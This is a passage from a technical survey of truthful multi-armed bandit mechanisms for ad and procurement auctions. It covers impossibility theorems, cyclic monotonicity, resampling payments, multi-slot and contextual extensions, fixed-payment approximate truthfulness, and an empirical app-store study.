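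An advertiser that values a click on ad 1 at 3 and a click on ad 2 at 4 gets no click if it bids honestly, but gets a click on ad 1 if it bids 2 and 1. To prevent this lie, the auctioneer must charge at least 3 more for the bids (2, 1) than for the bids (3, 4). But then an advertiser whose true values are 2 and 1 would pay at least 3 extra for a click worth 2, so it would rather bid (3, 4). The auctioneer therefore cannot set prices that prevent both lies.

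Even if the mechanism could see the whole click table, no correct payment would exist, because the conflict arises within a single table. Seeing the whole table would have removed the 2009 obstacle, which was missing information.

The conflict disappears when the advertiser cares about its average profit. If users click each ad half the time, an advertiser with values 3 and 4 earns 2 on average by bidding honestly and 1.50 by bidding (2, 1), so honest bidding is best even without payments. But for a fixed click table, the advertiser always wants the ad the user will click, even if a click on the other ad would be worth more.

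### The theorem and its proof

Babaioff and colleagues consider any allocation rule that some payment rule makes ex-post truthful. They fix one advertiser and the bids of all the others, and prove three results:

- If there is only one advertiser and the auctioneer never leaves the slot empty, the advertiser's bids have no effect on which ad appears in any round. This holds for deterministic and randomized rules.
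- If the rule is deterministic, there is a finite number B such that the advertiser's bids have no effect on its showings as long as they are all above B.
- If the rule is randomized, the share of the best possible welfare that it guarantees for all bids of this advertiser is no larger than if the auctioneer picked one of the advertiser's ads at random and showed it throughout. For a single advertiser with m ads, this share is 1/m.

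The proofs use a condition called weak monotonicity. Let C(b) be the list of clicks that the advertiser's ads receive when it bids the list b. The argument that proves Myerson's condition necessary applies to lists of bids as well and gives

(b′ − b) · (C(b′) − C(b)) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying ad by ad and adding up the results. If an advertiser raises all its bids and the clicks change on only one ad, that ad therefore cannot lose clicks.

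Now suppose there is one advertiser, the slot is never empty, and the bids affect the choice of ad in some round. Let t be the earliest such round across all click tables. Take two lists of bids that lead to different choices in round t, and a third list with a higher bid for every ad than either of them. The choice at the third list must differ from the choice at one of the first two lists, which we call b. Some ad always appears, so the ads' probabilities add up to 1 at both b and the third list. Some ad j must therefore have a lower probability at the third list than at b.

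The clicks from round t onwards are arbitrary, so suppose the user in round t clicks only ad j and nobody clicks afterwards. The advertiser's ads are shown in the same rounds before t under both lists of bids. Raising every bid therefore lowers the average number of clicks on ad j and leaves the averages for the other ads unchanged, which violates weak monotonicity.

Empty slots weaken this conclusion a little. Suppose the auctioneer shows ad 1 at a price of 5 per click if its bid is at least 5, and otherwise leaves the slot empty. This rule is truthful for every click table, and the bid matters, but only up to 5, so the result for deterministic rules needs the number B.

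For bids above B, there are two kinds of rounds. In the first kind, arbitrarily high bids can still leave the slot empty. No bids above B can win such a round, because otherwise the advertiser could lose a click by raising every bid. In the second kind, the slot is never empty, and the earlier argument applies. The result extends to several advertisers because, for this advertiser, a round that goes to a rival is the same as an empty round.

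For randomized rules, Babaioff and colleagues show that in each round, the probability of showing each ad hardly changes once all the bids are high and none is more than a fixed multiple of another. Suppose an advertiser places equal, high bids on two ads and users click everything. One of the ads gets at most half of the showings. If the advertiser raises its bid for that ad a hundredfold, the ad still gets at most about half, so the rule achieves at most about 50.5% of the welfare of always showing the better ad. With larger multiples, this limit approaches one half.

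An auctioneer who requires truthfulness for every click table can still pick one ad per advertiser at random before the sale and run the resampled NewCB on those ads. The bids then determine which advertiser wins, but not which of its ads appears.

### Cyclic monotonicity

Requiring truthfulness only on average over clicks allows more mechanisms. Working out how many more requires the condition that replaces Myerson's when an advertiser has several private values.

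Arrange any number of bid lists b¹, b², …, bᵏ in a circle. An advertiser whose values are one of these lists must not gain by bidding the next one:

bʲ · C(bʲ) − P(bʲ) ≥ bʲ · C(bʲ⁺¹) − P(bʲ⁺¹).

Adding these inequalities around the circle cancels all the payments:

Σ_j bʲ · ( C(bʲ) − C(bʲ⁺¹) ) ≥ 0.

A rule is cyclically monotone if this holds for every circle. In 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet proved that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary for a truthful payment rule to exist, whatever form the private information takes.

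Weak monotonicity is cyclic monotonicity applied only to cycles of two lists. According to *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022), it is enough for truthful payments to exist if the possible values form a convex set and the rule has finitely many outcomes. A deterministic ad auction with a fixed click table meets both conditions, but a rule whose probabilities vary smoothly with the bids fails the second.

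Suppose that bids lie between 0 and 1, and that ad 1 gets 10 + 10·b_2 clicks on average while ad 2 gets 10 − 10·b_1. Every pair of bid lists satisfies weak monotonicity, but these three cause trouble:

| Values | Clicks on ad 1 | Clicks on ad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 0 |

An advertiser with values (0, 0) cares only about the price, so bidding (0, 0) must not cost more than bidding (1, 0). An advertiser with values (1, 1) gets clicks worth 20 by bidding either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so (1, 1) must not cost more than (0, 0). So (1, 1) must not cost more than (1, 0). But an advertiser with values (1, 0) would get clicks worth 10 more by bidding (1, 1), so (1, 1) must cost at least 10 more than (1, 0).

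Convexity gives a quicker test for cyclic monotonicity. Under a truthful mechanism, an advertiser's profit is the maximum of many linear functions of its values, one for each possible bid, so it is convex. The slope of the profit in the direction of one ad's value is that ad's number of clicks. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a rule is cyclically monotone exactly when its outcomes are the slopes of a convex function.

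With one ad, this means that clicks rise with the bid. With two ads and smooth click counts, raising the bid for ad 1 must also change the clicks on ad 2 by as much as raising the bid for ad 2 by the same amount changes the clicks on ad 1. Under the table's rule, these changes are −10 and +10, so the rule fails this condition.

### Scaling all the bids by one factor

For a cyclically monotone rule, the truthful payment that charges nothing for a bid of zero is

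P(b) = b · C(b) − ∫₀¹ b · C(tb) dt.

As in Myerson's formula, the advertiser pays its full bid for every click and gets back the area under a curve. The curve plots the value of the clicks, measured at the advertiser's actual bids, as all its bids rise together from zero.

The formula involves only scaled-down copies of the actual bids. These copies differ only in the scale t, so the auctioneer can treat t as the advertiser's single private number and use resampling. It draws one random factor for each advertiser, as in the 2010 mechanism, and multiplies all of that advertiser's bids by it. The rest of the mechanism is unchanged.

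For example, suppose r = 0.1 and an advertiser bids 2 for ad 1 and 1 for ad 2. If the random factor is 0.6, the rule runs with bids of 1.20 and 0.60. If the ads then get 30 and 50 clicks, these are worth 2 × 30 + 1 × 50 = 110 at the original bids, and the advertiser receives 1/r − 1 = 9 times this amount, or 990.

By the 2010 theorem, an advertiser cannot gain by scaling all its bids together, but it might still gain by changing their ratios. Babaioff and colleagues rule this out by showing that the modified rule is also cyclically monotone. For any fixed value of the random factor, the original rule satisfies the inequality for the scaled bid lists. Dividing by the factor gives the inequality for the modified rule, and averaging over the factors preserves it. The modified rule therefore has a truthful payment, given by the formula above, and resampling produces that payment on average.

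The method requires that values are never negative and that any scaled-down version of an advertiser's values is also possible. It has the same guarantees and drawbacks as the 2010 method, except that cyclic monotonicity replaces monotonicity.

Babaioff and colleagues report that others have used the method to save computation, for example when scheduling batch jobs in the cloud. The refund estimate of Archer and colleagues extends in the same way when the rule can run more than once. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) describes a version that uses one extra run per participant and scales all of that participant's values by a single uniform random number.

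Payments are therefore no obstacle, even in a bandit auction. The difficulty is to find a cyclically monotone rule that learns.

### Why the usual methods fail

The VCG auction chooses the outcome with the highest welfare, which requires knowing the click rates. One substitute is to test the ads and then commit to the one with the highest bid times test clicks. This policy is truthful for every click table when each advertiser has one ad, but it may not be truthful even on average when advertisers have several.

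Suppose one advertiser has two ads, and users click ad 1 20% of the time and ad 2 80% of the time. The auctioneer shows each ad once and then commits to one. The bids matter only if users click both ads in the test. In that case, an advertiser with values 4 and 3 gets ad 1, worth 0.80 per showing, although ad 2 is worth 2.40. It could get ad 2 by bidding (1, 2) and gain 1.60 per showing, so to prevent this the auctioneer must charge at least 1.60 more for the bids (1, 2) than for (4, 3). But an advertiser with values 1 and 2 gains only 1.60 − 0.20 = 1.40 from getting ad 2 instead of ad 1, so it would rather bid (4, 3).

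The standard alternative to VCG is a maximal-in-distributional-range (MIDR) rule. The auctioneer fixes a range of probability distributions over outcomes in advance and always picks the one with the highest expected welfare for the reported values. Payments like those of VCG then make truthful reporting optimal. Wilkens and Sivan had shown how to collect such payments with a single run of the rule.

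Babaioff and colleagues proved that this does not help if the range is the same for all click rates. For fixed bids, an option's welfare is the sum of a_j b_j μ_j over all ads, where a_j is the average number of showings the option gives to ad j. The rule picks the option with the largest sum, so halving all the click rates also halves its welfare.

The welfare of any rule is also a polynomial in the click rates, for the same reason as the average payments in the 2009 construction. A polynomial that always halves when all its variables halve has only linear terms, so the welfare is a sum of fixed multiples of the click rates. The auctioneer could have achieved the same welfare by fixing each ad's share of the showings in advance and ignoring the clicks. If m ads have equal bids, at least one of them gets no more than 1/m of the showings, and that may be the only ad that users click.

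A third method lets each advertiser choose from a menu of outcomes and prices that does not depend on its own bids. Every mechanism in which honesty is always the best strategy is equivalent to such a menu, if participants can work out what each item is worth to them. An advertiser that does not know its click rates cannot tell whether 10,000 showings of its boots ad are worth a price of 500. The auctioneer cannot sell a fixed number of clicks instead, because it cannot guarantee that users will click.

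### A rule that beats random choice

Babaioff and colleagues instead constructed a cyclically monotone rule directly. They know of only one earlier mechanism built in this way, a 2007 design by Lavi and Swamy for assigning jobs to machines. The 2013 rule requires values and bids of at most 1. For m ads in total, it works as follows:

1. For T_0 rounds, the auctioneer shows an ad chosen uniformly at random. Let n_j be the number of clicks on ad j.
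2. In each later round, the auctioneer shows ad j with probability b_j n_j / T_0. With the remaining probability it shows a random ad.

Write w_j = b_j μ_j for the value of showing ad j, and w̄ for the average of these values over all the ads. On average over the test clicks, ad j appears in a later round with probability

1/m + (w_j − w̄)/m.

One test round is enough to produce these probabilities, but more rounds make the result less erratic.

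The click counts pass the slope test because they are the slopes of a convex function of the bids, namely w̄ plus half the variance of the w_j across the ads. In a longer argument, Babaioff and colleagues express an advertiser's bids in terms of its clicks and check that the resulting price function has the right curvature. They report that this check fails for several promising rules with higher welfare.

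Resampling then gives a stochastically truthful mechanism. Before the small loss from resampling, the average welfare in each later round is

w̄ + variance of the w_j.

Showing a random ad yields w̄, so with two or more advertisers the rule beats random choice if r is small enough and the ads are not all equally valuable to show. The gain is at most 0.25 per round, and the rule's welfare is always less than twice that of random choice.

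The table compares the rule with the simpler mechanism that picks one random ad per advertiser and then learns which of those ads is best. The figures are welfare per round, excluding the welfare lost while learning.

| Advertiser 1's ads | Advertiser 2's ads | Random ad | 2013 rule | One random ad per advertiser | Best ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
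| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0304 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The 2013 rule does better in the first case, where one advertiser owns most of the ads and the rival's ad is worthless. Babaioff and colleagues prove a general result for cases of this kind. With realistic click rates, as in the last row, the rule gains only about 1% over random choice. A longer sale doesn't improve any of these figures, so regret grows in proportion to T.

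### One advertiser

The proof of Babaioff and colleagues needs at least two advertisers, so for a single advertiser they add a dummy whose only ad brings no value when the rule picks it. If the advertiser has two ads worth 1 and 0 per showing, the rule earns 5/9 per round, compared with 1/2 for choosing between the two ads at random. If the better ad is worth less than 0.75, random choice earns more.

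Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for beating random choice. Let σ be the average of the squared values per showing divided by the square of their average, and let ε be a lower bound on the best ad's value per showing. The condition is

σ > 1 + (m+1)/(mε) + (m+1)/(ε(T−1)).

Since σ is at most m, two ads can never meet this condition, even in cases such as 1 and 0 where the rule wins.

The dummy is unnecessary because the slope test works for any number of advertisers, including one. Without the dummy, the rule earns 0.75 in the example with values 1 and 0, and it beats random choice whenever the two ads differ in value.

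For one advertiser with two ads, a small change even lets the auctioneer learn. In each of K test rounds, with K odd, the auctioneer shows a random ad. If the user clicks ad j, the auctioneer records a vote for ad j with probability b_j. Otherwise it records a vote for a random ad. Each vote goes to ad 1 with probability 1/2 + (w_1 − w_2)/4. The ad with more votes gets all the remaining rounds.

The probability that ad 1 wins depends only on w_1 − w_2 and rises with it, so the average click counts are again the slopes of a convex function. With a single vote, each ad wins with the same probability as under the 2013 rule. With K votes, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average loss in each remaining round to about 1.2/√K. If K is about T^(2/3), the total regret is of order T^(2/3), and resampling makes the rule stochastically truthful. With three or more ads, the clicks must respond symmetrically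 for every pair of ads, and it is not obvious that a simple vote achieves this.

### Since 2013

Babaioff and colleagues called it a major open problem to design a stochastically truthful mechanism with the best possible welfare for any number of ads and advertisers. In the 2015 version of their earlier paper, they still listed several ads per advertiser as a direction to explore, and no later paper appears to have solved the problem. In the 2026 procurement auction of Chen and colleagues, each bidder has a single private number.

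Using cyclic monotonicity directly has worked elsewhere. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes an auction in which advertisers try to influence a language model's reply, which the auctioneer chooses from a limited set of candidates. VCG payments would make honesty optimal only if this choice had already converged to the best distribution over replies. The auction's allocation rule is cyclically monotone for any set of candidates, so payments based on that property always make honesty optimal.

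The best allocation can also be impossible to make truthful when each advertiser has only one private value. *Truthful Bandit Mechanisms for Repeated Two-stage Ad Auctions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies platforms with too many ads to predict every click rate accurately. In each round, a fast first stage selects a few ads, and an accurate model then predicts their click rates for a second-price auction.

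In an example from Li and colleagues, the first stage selects two of three ads. With equal bids, the best choice is ads 1 and 2, and ad 1 wins 70% of the auctions. If advertiser 1 raises its bid by half, the best choice becomes ads 1 and 3. Ad 3 is a steadier competitor, and ad 1 now wins only 50%. The best allocation is therefore not monotone, and Li and colleagues prove that every stochastically truthful mechanism has regret proportional to T on some instances. They instead use a selection rule that guarantees about 32% of the best possible welfare. Their mechanism, which tests first and then commits, has regret of order T^(2/3) relative to that 32% share and is truthful for every table of predicted click rates.

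## Several slots, user contexts and nearly truthful mechanisms, 2010–2026

A search page usually has several ad slots, and the website often knows something about the person searching. Researchers have extended the results of 2009 and 2010 to both situations, still assuming that each advertiser has one value per click and knows it.

### Several slots

Suppose a page has two slots, and the auctioneer ranks the ads by their bids. Advertisers 1, 2 and 3 bid 3, 2 and 1, and the user clicks ad 1 in the top slot. Under Myerson's rule, advertiser 1 pays the lowest bid that would have won the click. With a bid between 1 and 2, ad 1 would have appeared in the second slot. If the user would have clicked it there too, advertiser 1 pays 1, and otherwise 2. The auctioneer cannot tell which price applies, because the user saw ad 1 only in the top slot.

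This auction has only one round, so learning does not cause the problem. Wilkens and Sivan studied such auctions in 2010. The usual remedy is to charge an average price based on estimates. If the auctioneer expects an ad to get half as many clicks in the second slot as at the top, it charges 1.50 per click at the top and 1 per click in the second slot. But the advertiser may disagree with the estimate. Suppose a click is worth 3 to advertiser 1, which believes its ad would get 90% as many clicks in the second slot. For each click it expects at the top, it earns 3 − 1.50 = 1.50 there, but it would earn 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.80 in the second slot. It therefore prefers to bid below 2 and take the second slot. With a single slot, a wrong estimate would not give it a reason to lie, because the price per click would be the lowest bid that wins.

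Resampling works without an estimate. The auctioneer occasionally lowers advertiser 1's bid enough to move ad 1 to the second slot, then sees whether the user clicks it there. With r = 0.1 and the rival bids unchanged, advertiser 1 pays 1.87 on average if the user would click only at the top and 1.00 if the user would click in either slot, close to the exact prices of 2 and 1. As in the single-slot auction, the advertiser receives a large payment, here 27, when its ad gets a click after the auctioneer has lowered its bid.

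Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2010), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, extended the 2009 characterization of deterministic truthful mechanisms to several slots. Their click table has an entry for every combination of ad, slot and round. If any pattern of clicks is possible, a user might click an ad in the second slot but ignore it at the top. An advertiser whose higher bid moved its ad to the top would then lose a click by bidding more. They conclude that a truthful mechanism must be strongly pointwise monotone, which means that an ad keeps the same slot when its advertiser bids more, so a bid can affect whether an ad appears but not which slot it gets.

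Their proof omits the case where a higher bid also wins earlier rounds, whose clicks could make up for the lost one. Babaioff and colleagues' argument for a single slot closes this gap by comparing two click tables that differ only in whether the user would have clicked in the slot that the ad left. The auctioneer cannot tell the two tables apart at the higher bid, but they require different payments.

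Strong pointwise monotonicity makes regret grow in proportion to T. Suppose that users click any ad 20% of the time in the top slot and 10% in the second. In one sale, a click is worth 2 to advertiser 1 and 1 to advertiser 2. In another sale, the values are swapped. The best order puts the ad with the higher value per click on top and is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.50 per round, while the reverse order is worth 0.40.

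For a given click table, no strongly pointwise monotone rule can choose the best order in the same round of both sales. If it did, ad 2 would be second in one sale and ad 1 would be second in the other. If the lower bidder in each sale then raised its bid to 2, it would have to keep the second slot. But the bids would now be the same in both sales, so both ads would have to be second at once, which is impossible. In each round, the rule therefore loses at least 0.10 in at least one of the two sales. Over a million rounds, it loses at least 50,000 in one of them.

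Truthful mechanisms in this setting must also satisfy a version of weak separation. If a click on an ad in some slot can affect advertiser i's later showings when i bids low, the auctioneer must still show that ad in that slot when i bids more. Das Sarma and colleagues show that the two conditions are sufficient for truthfulness when the rule is deterministic and non-degenerate.

A user who clicks an ad low on the page would probably also have clicked it at the top. If this always holds, a truthful mechanism may let a higher bid move an ad up the page, but not down. Das Sarma and colleagues prove that this weaker form of monotonicity and weak separation are then necessary for truthfulness, but no longer sufficient. For example, the one-round auction with bids of 3, 2 and 1 satisfies both conditions, since higher bids only move ads up and there are no later rounds to influence, but the auctioneer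 cannot compute advertiser 1's payment. Das Sarma and colleagues left open which rules are truthful in this setting.

They also give complete characterizations for other versions of the auction, but with a weaker notion of truthfulness. In one version, the auctioneer computes all payments from click rates in past auctions and uses new clicks only to choose ads. Honest bidding is then best for an advertiser who believes the old rates, so the auction has the same weakness as the average price of 1.50. In another version, each click rate is the product of an unknown factor for the ad and a known factor for the slot, and the auctioneer estimates the ad's factor during the sale. Das Sarma and colleagues assume that an advertiser's bid does not affect this estimate. They did not prove a regret bound, but they simulated a mechanism that tests the ads in rotation for the first T^(2/3) rounds. With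 four ads and two slots, its worst-case regret was close to 5.7 · T^(2/3) and average regret close to a third of T^(2/3).

Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò proved bounds for a two-phase mechanism with several slots in 2012. They measured the loss in revenue compared with a VCG auction that knows the click rates. In their model, the chance that a user looks at an ad can depend on its position and on the ads above it. Testing is faster than with one slot, because each test round shows K ads, where K is the number of slots. After T_0 free test rounds, each of the n ads has had about K · T_0 / n showings, so its estimated click rate is off by about √(n / (K · T_0)). If the slot effects are known, the loss is on the order of

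K · T_0 + K · T · √(n / (K · T_0)),

times the highest value of a click. The first term is the revenue from K slots that the auctioneer gives away during testing, and the second comes from wrong prices in K slots afterwards. The total is smallest when T_0 is about (n/K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and is then on the order of K^(2/3) n^(1/3) T^(2/3). The loss grows with T at the same rate as for a single slot.

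The longer version, *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (2014), also covers the opposite case, in which the auctioneer knows how attractive each ad is but not how much each slot matters. The auctioneer can still order the ads correctly, because ranking them by bid times click rate is best however large the differences between slots are. But the truthful prices depend on the size of those differences, so the auctioneer has to learn them to charge correctly.

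### Choosing an ad for each user

When the website knows something about each user, the best ad can differ between users. In *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions*, Abhishek, Jain and Gujar (2020) describe the user in round t by a list x_t of d numbers between 0 and 1, called the context. The click rate of ad i for this user is θ_i · x_t, a weighted sum of the numbers with unknown weights θ_i. A click is worth the same to an advertiser whichever user makes it, so each advertiser still submits a single bid. Regret is now measured against showing each user the best ad for that user.

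According to Abhishek and colleagues, the only earlier mechanism for ad auctions with contexts was that of Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò, which separates testing from earning. They instead adapted NewCB, the 2010 elimination rule that is monotone for every click table. Their rule, ELinUCB-SB, works as follows:

1. The auctioneer divides the sale into batches of equal size, which rotate through the ads. If the ad whose turn it is has not been removed, every user in the batch sees it.
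2. From the clicks in these batches, the auctioneer estimates the ad's weights and computes a lower and an upper bound on its bid times its click rate for an average user. As in NewCB, the bounds can only tighten.
3. If the ad has been removed, the auctioneer shows each user in the batch the remaining ad with the highest bid times estimated click rate for that user. It ignores the clicks.
4. The auctioneer permanently removes an ad when its upper bound falls below another ad's lower bound.

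The rule is monotone for the same reasons as NewCB. A remaining ad's click record does not depend on the bids, and a higher bid can only remove rivals earlier and raise the ad's own score in the vacant batches. The batches let the auctioneer average over many users before comparing ads, which lowers the regret considerably in practice, but they are not what makes the rule monotone.

The published algorithm undermines this argument because it updates its description of the average user only in batches where the ad is still in the sale. A bid that removes a rival early would therefore change this description, which would change the bounds of the other ads. The auctioneer sees every context, so it could solve the problem by averaging over all users so far.

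Abhishek and colleagues apply resampling to turn the rule into a mechanism. Honest bidding is then best on average over the mechanism's coin flips, for every click table and every sequence of users. They specify in their model that an advertiser never receives money, but with resampling this holds only on average.

The regret of ELinUCB-SB can grow in proportion to T, because the rule compares ads by their value for an average user and eventually removes all but one. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user and every click is worth 1. Users of the first kind click ad 1 with probability 0.10 and ad 2 with probability 0.03. For users of the second kind, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.08. Ad 1 has the higher average, 0.06 against 0.055, so the rule eventually removes ad 2. From then on, it loses an average of 0.06 on every user of the second kind, or about 30,000 over a million rounds.

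Abhishek and colleagues therefore designed a second rule, SupLinUCB-S, which drops ads separately for each user. It compares the ads in several stages, and the lead that an ad needs over a rival to knock it out halves from one stage to the next. The auctioneer records a click only if the ad whose turn it is still has an uncertain estimate at that stage. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

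n² √(d T log T).

This is n times the bound that Abhishek and colleagues give for honest bids, and they call the factor n the price of truthfulness. They state that the rule is monotone for every click table, so resampling applies here too. In their simulations, both mechanisms had lower regret than the 2012 mechanism. ELinUCB-SB also did much better than SupLinUCB-S in sales of fewer than a million rounds, despite its weaker worst-case bound.

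### Fixing the prices early

Chen and colleagues avoid rebates by accepting a small incentive to lie. In their 2026 procurement auction, a platform, such as an electricity grid buying reserve power, buys a service from one of n producers in each of T rounds, or buys nothing. Each round falls into one of g contexts that the platform can tell apart, such as combinations of weather and demand. Producer i has a private cost k_i between 0 and 1 and submits one asking price b_i before the sale. Its service has an unknown average value μ_ic in context c, so the platform has n · g averages to learn.

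If the platform knew these averages, it would choose the producer with the highest μ_ic − b_i, provided that this is positive, and pay it

μ_ic − max(0, highest μ_jc − b_j among the other producers),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the highest price that producer i could have asked and still been chosen.

The exactly truthful mechanism replaces the averages with estimates from M test rounds. During testing, the platform chooses producers without looking at their asking prices and pays each one 1, which covers any possible cost. It then fixes the estimates and uses them both to choose producers and to set payments. An asking price cannot affect the estimates, and a chosen producer's payment does not depend on its own asking price, so honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. Each average gets about M/(ng) tests, which leaves an error of about √(ng/M). The regret, up to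 logarithmic factors, is therefore at most of order

M + T · √(ng/M).

Setting M = (ng)^(1/3) T^(2/3) makes both terms of that order. With three producers, three contexts and a million rounds, testing takes about 20,800 rounds. The bound holds only if every context comes up often enough during testing.

The second mechanism, UCB with frozen payments, needs only about √(ngT) test rounds, or 3,000 in the same example. The platform uses these tests to fix the payment formula for the rest of the sale, but it keeps learning which producer to choose. In each later round, it chooses the producer with the highest upper confidence bound on value minus asking price. If producers bid honestly, regret is of order √(ngT) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for a UCB algorithm without incentive problems.

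Honesty is no longer exactly optimal, because the platform's choices improve as it learns but its payments stay based on the tests. Suppose there is one producer, whose service is worth 0.60 on average, but the tests suggested 0.63, so the platform pays 0.63. If the producer's cost is 0.61, the platform should not buy from it, and an honest producer soon loses the business. By asking for 0.59 instead, the producer is chosen in almost every round and earns 0.02 each time. If the tests had suggested 0.57, an honest producer with a cost of 0.59 would lose 0.02 per round, so it would ask for more to avoid being chosen.

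Chen and colleagues limit the gain from lying by comparing both honest and dishonest producers with the ideal auction. If the fixed payments are off by at most η, no lie can earn more than η per round above the ideal profit. An honest producer falls short of the ideal profit by at most η per round, plus at most 1 in each round in which the platform makes the wrong choice. The total gain from lying is therefore at most

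2ηT + the number of wrong choices under honest bidding.

The payment error η is about √(ng/M). To limit the number of wrong choices, Chen and colleagues assume a margin condition, under which the best option leads the second-best by at least ρ in every context. The UCB rule then makes at most about ng/ρ² wrong choices, up to logarithms.

For a fixed number of producers and contexts, the gain from lying is at most of order T^(3/4) in total, or T^(−1/4) per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the per-round bound is 0.032 after a million rounds and 0.006 after a billion. The bound requires the lead ρ to be at least of order T^(−3/8), but the constant and the logarithm matter. With three producers, three contexts and a million rounds, ρ must be at least about 0.07 even if the unspecified constant is only 1. Chen and colleagues argue that smaller leads are rare if costs and values vary smoothly.

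Babaioff and colleagues objected to approximate truthfulness in 2009 because one advertiser's small lie can make others' lies more profitable. Chen and colleagues' bound partly answers this objection because it does not require the other producers to be honest. But it requires the margin condition to hold for the prices they actually ask, and a rival could violate that condition by asking a price that makes its option nearly tie with the best one.

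Chen and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with fixed payments can do much better. If M test rounds determine the payments, then

gain from lying + C · regret ≥ c · (M + (T − M)/√M),

where c and C are positive constants. The M test rounds are costly because the platform ignores the asking prices in them. The other term comes from an example like the one above. After M tests, the payment is typically off by about 1/√M, so a producer with a cost just above the true value, or one with a cost just below it, can gain by imitating the other. The platform can remove this temptation only by treating both in the same way, and it then makes the wrong choice for one of them.

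A mechanism of this kind can run only about √T test rounds if its regret is to stay at order √T, so the gain from lying must be of order T^(3/4). The right-hand side is smallest when M is of order T^(2/3), but the exactly truthful mechanism has the same regret at that point and leaves no gain from lying. The lower bound applies to a producer who sees the test results before choosing an asking price. Producers in the actual mechanism choose first, so their gain may be smaller.

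The bound does not apply to resampling. Each context has its own records, so the argument that UCB1 is monotone on average over clicks should apply to each context separately. Resampling could then make the platform's rule truthful on average over outcomes with regret of order √T, but it would occasionally require very large payments. Chen and colleagues mention resampling but do not compare the two approaches.

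They simulated their mechanisms with three producers and three contexts. To test the effect of lying, they searched for profitable asking prices on a grid with steps of 0.1, using the simulated outcomes, which real producers would not know in advance. The table gives the average regret:

| Rounds | Fixed payments, honest prices | Fixed payments, prices from the search | Exactly truthful mechanism |
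|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

In short sales, lying can eliminate the advantage of continued learning, although the figure of 805 has a standard error of 324. In long sales, lying makes almost no difference to welfare. But this is an easy case, because the best producer leads by at least 0.25 in every context. The table also does not show how much the liars gained.

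### Advertisers in an app store

Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, studied whether advertisers exploit an imperfect mechanism, using data from the leading Android app store in a large Asian country. The store sells one sponsored slot for each search. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing an install rate for each app and keyword at random from its current beliefs. Each app's score is its bid times its drawn rate, and the highest score wins. The winning app's developer pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the second-highest score divided by the app's drawn rate.

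This auction is truthful for an advertiser who cares only about the current search, but one who plans ahead may want to lie. The store starts every new app with an average expected install rate of 0.1, although the median rate for new apps is only 0.0013. An established app that pays more because of a newcomer's inflated score could bid low for a while and let the newcomer win. The newcomer's score would fall as users failed to install it, and the established app could then return to its old bid and pay less.

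Rashid and colleagues found no sign of this. Established apps did not lower their bids after an hour when installs cost them more, and about 38% of bids for a given app and keyword stayed constant all week. Rashid and colleagues also estimated how much weight bidders put on future profits, and the best estimate was zero for 93.6% of the established apps and keywords.

They then used the bids as estimates of the advertisers' values and simulated other starting beliefs, using 5.18 million searches for 1,800 keywords. Welfare was highest when the store expected new apps to have an install rate of 0.002. Revenue was highest at 0.1, the top of the range they considered, where it was about 32% higher than at 0.002 and welfare was about 5% lower.

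Most of the extra revenue came from searches in which a new app finished second. Suppose an established app has an install rate of 2% and bids 10, for a score of 0.20, and its nearest established rival has a score of 0.05. The winner pays 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.50 per install. If a new app bids 1.50 and the store assumes an install rate of 10%, the new app's score is 0.15, and the same winner pays 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.50. The effect was largest for keywords with one dominant app.

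An auction that used upper confidence bounds instead of random draws earned about 25% more than Thompson sampling at 0.1 and gave new apps the same share of showings. Ads that rarely win keep a large confidence bonus, which raises the second-highest score. Devanur and Kakade's revenue bound treats learning as a cost, but it assumes that advertisers plan ahead. If they don't, a platform can earn more while it is uncertain about the losing ads than it would if it knew the rates. Rashid and colleagues warn that platforms could use this to raise prices without advertisers seeing it, and they suggest disclosure rules as a possible remedy.

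Rashid and colleagues also simulated established apps that valued future profits almost as much as current ones. Revenue still rose with the assumed rate for new apps, and at the highest rate it was only about 9% lower than with advertisers who do not plan ahead. Strong new competitors arrived about once every 70 auctions, so pushing down one rival's score helped only briefly. However, advertisers in this store managed their budgets by hand, with no evidence of the automated budget control now common on other platforms.

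## Advertisers who learn their own value, 2010–2026

Almost every mechanism so far assumes that advertisers know what a click is worth to them, but a new shop usually doesn't. It earns money only when someone who clicks its ad buys something, so it has to count sales for a while to learn how often that happens. The auctioneer can't count them, because only the shop sees the sales.

### Why one bid is not enough

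Suppose everyone knows that an established shop's ad is worth 0.50 per showing. A new shop's ad has a 40% chance of being worth 1 per showing and a 60% chance of being worth 0. Its value is the same in every round, so a single showing reveals it. The sale lasts 100 rounds.

If each shop bids once before the sale, the new shop's honest bid is its average value, 0.40. The established shop then gets every round, for a total value of 50. The auctioneer could do better by showing the new ad once and asking the new shop what the showing was worth. If the answer is 1, the new shop keeps the slot, and otherwise the established shop takes over. The average total is then 0.40 + 99 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.50) = 69.7.

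This plan requires a report from the new shop after round 1. If results are noisy, the auctioneer needs a report after every showing. The mechanism then has to be truthful for all these reports, and an advertiser has many more ways to lie. For example, it can exaggerate early results to keep the slot, or report honestly until the auctioneer's estimates have settled and then start lying.

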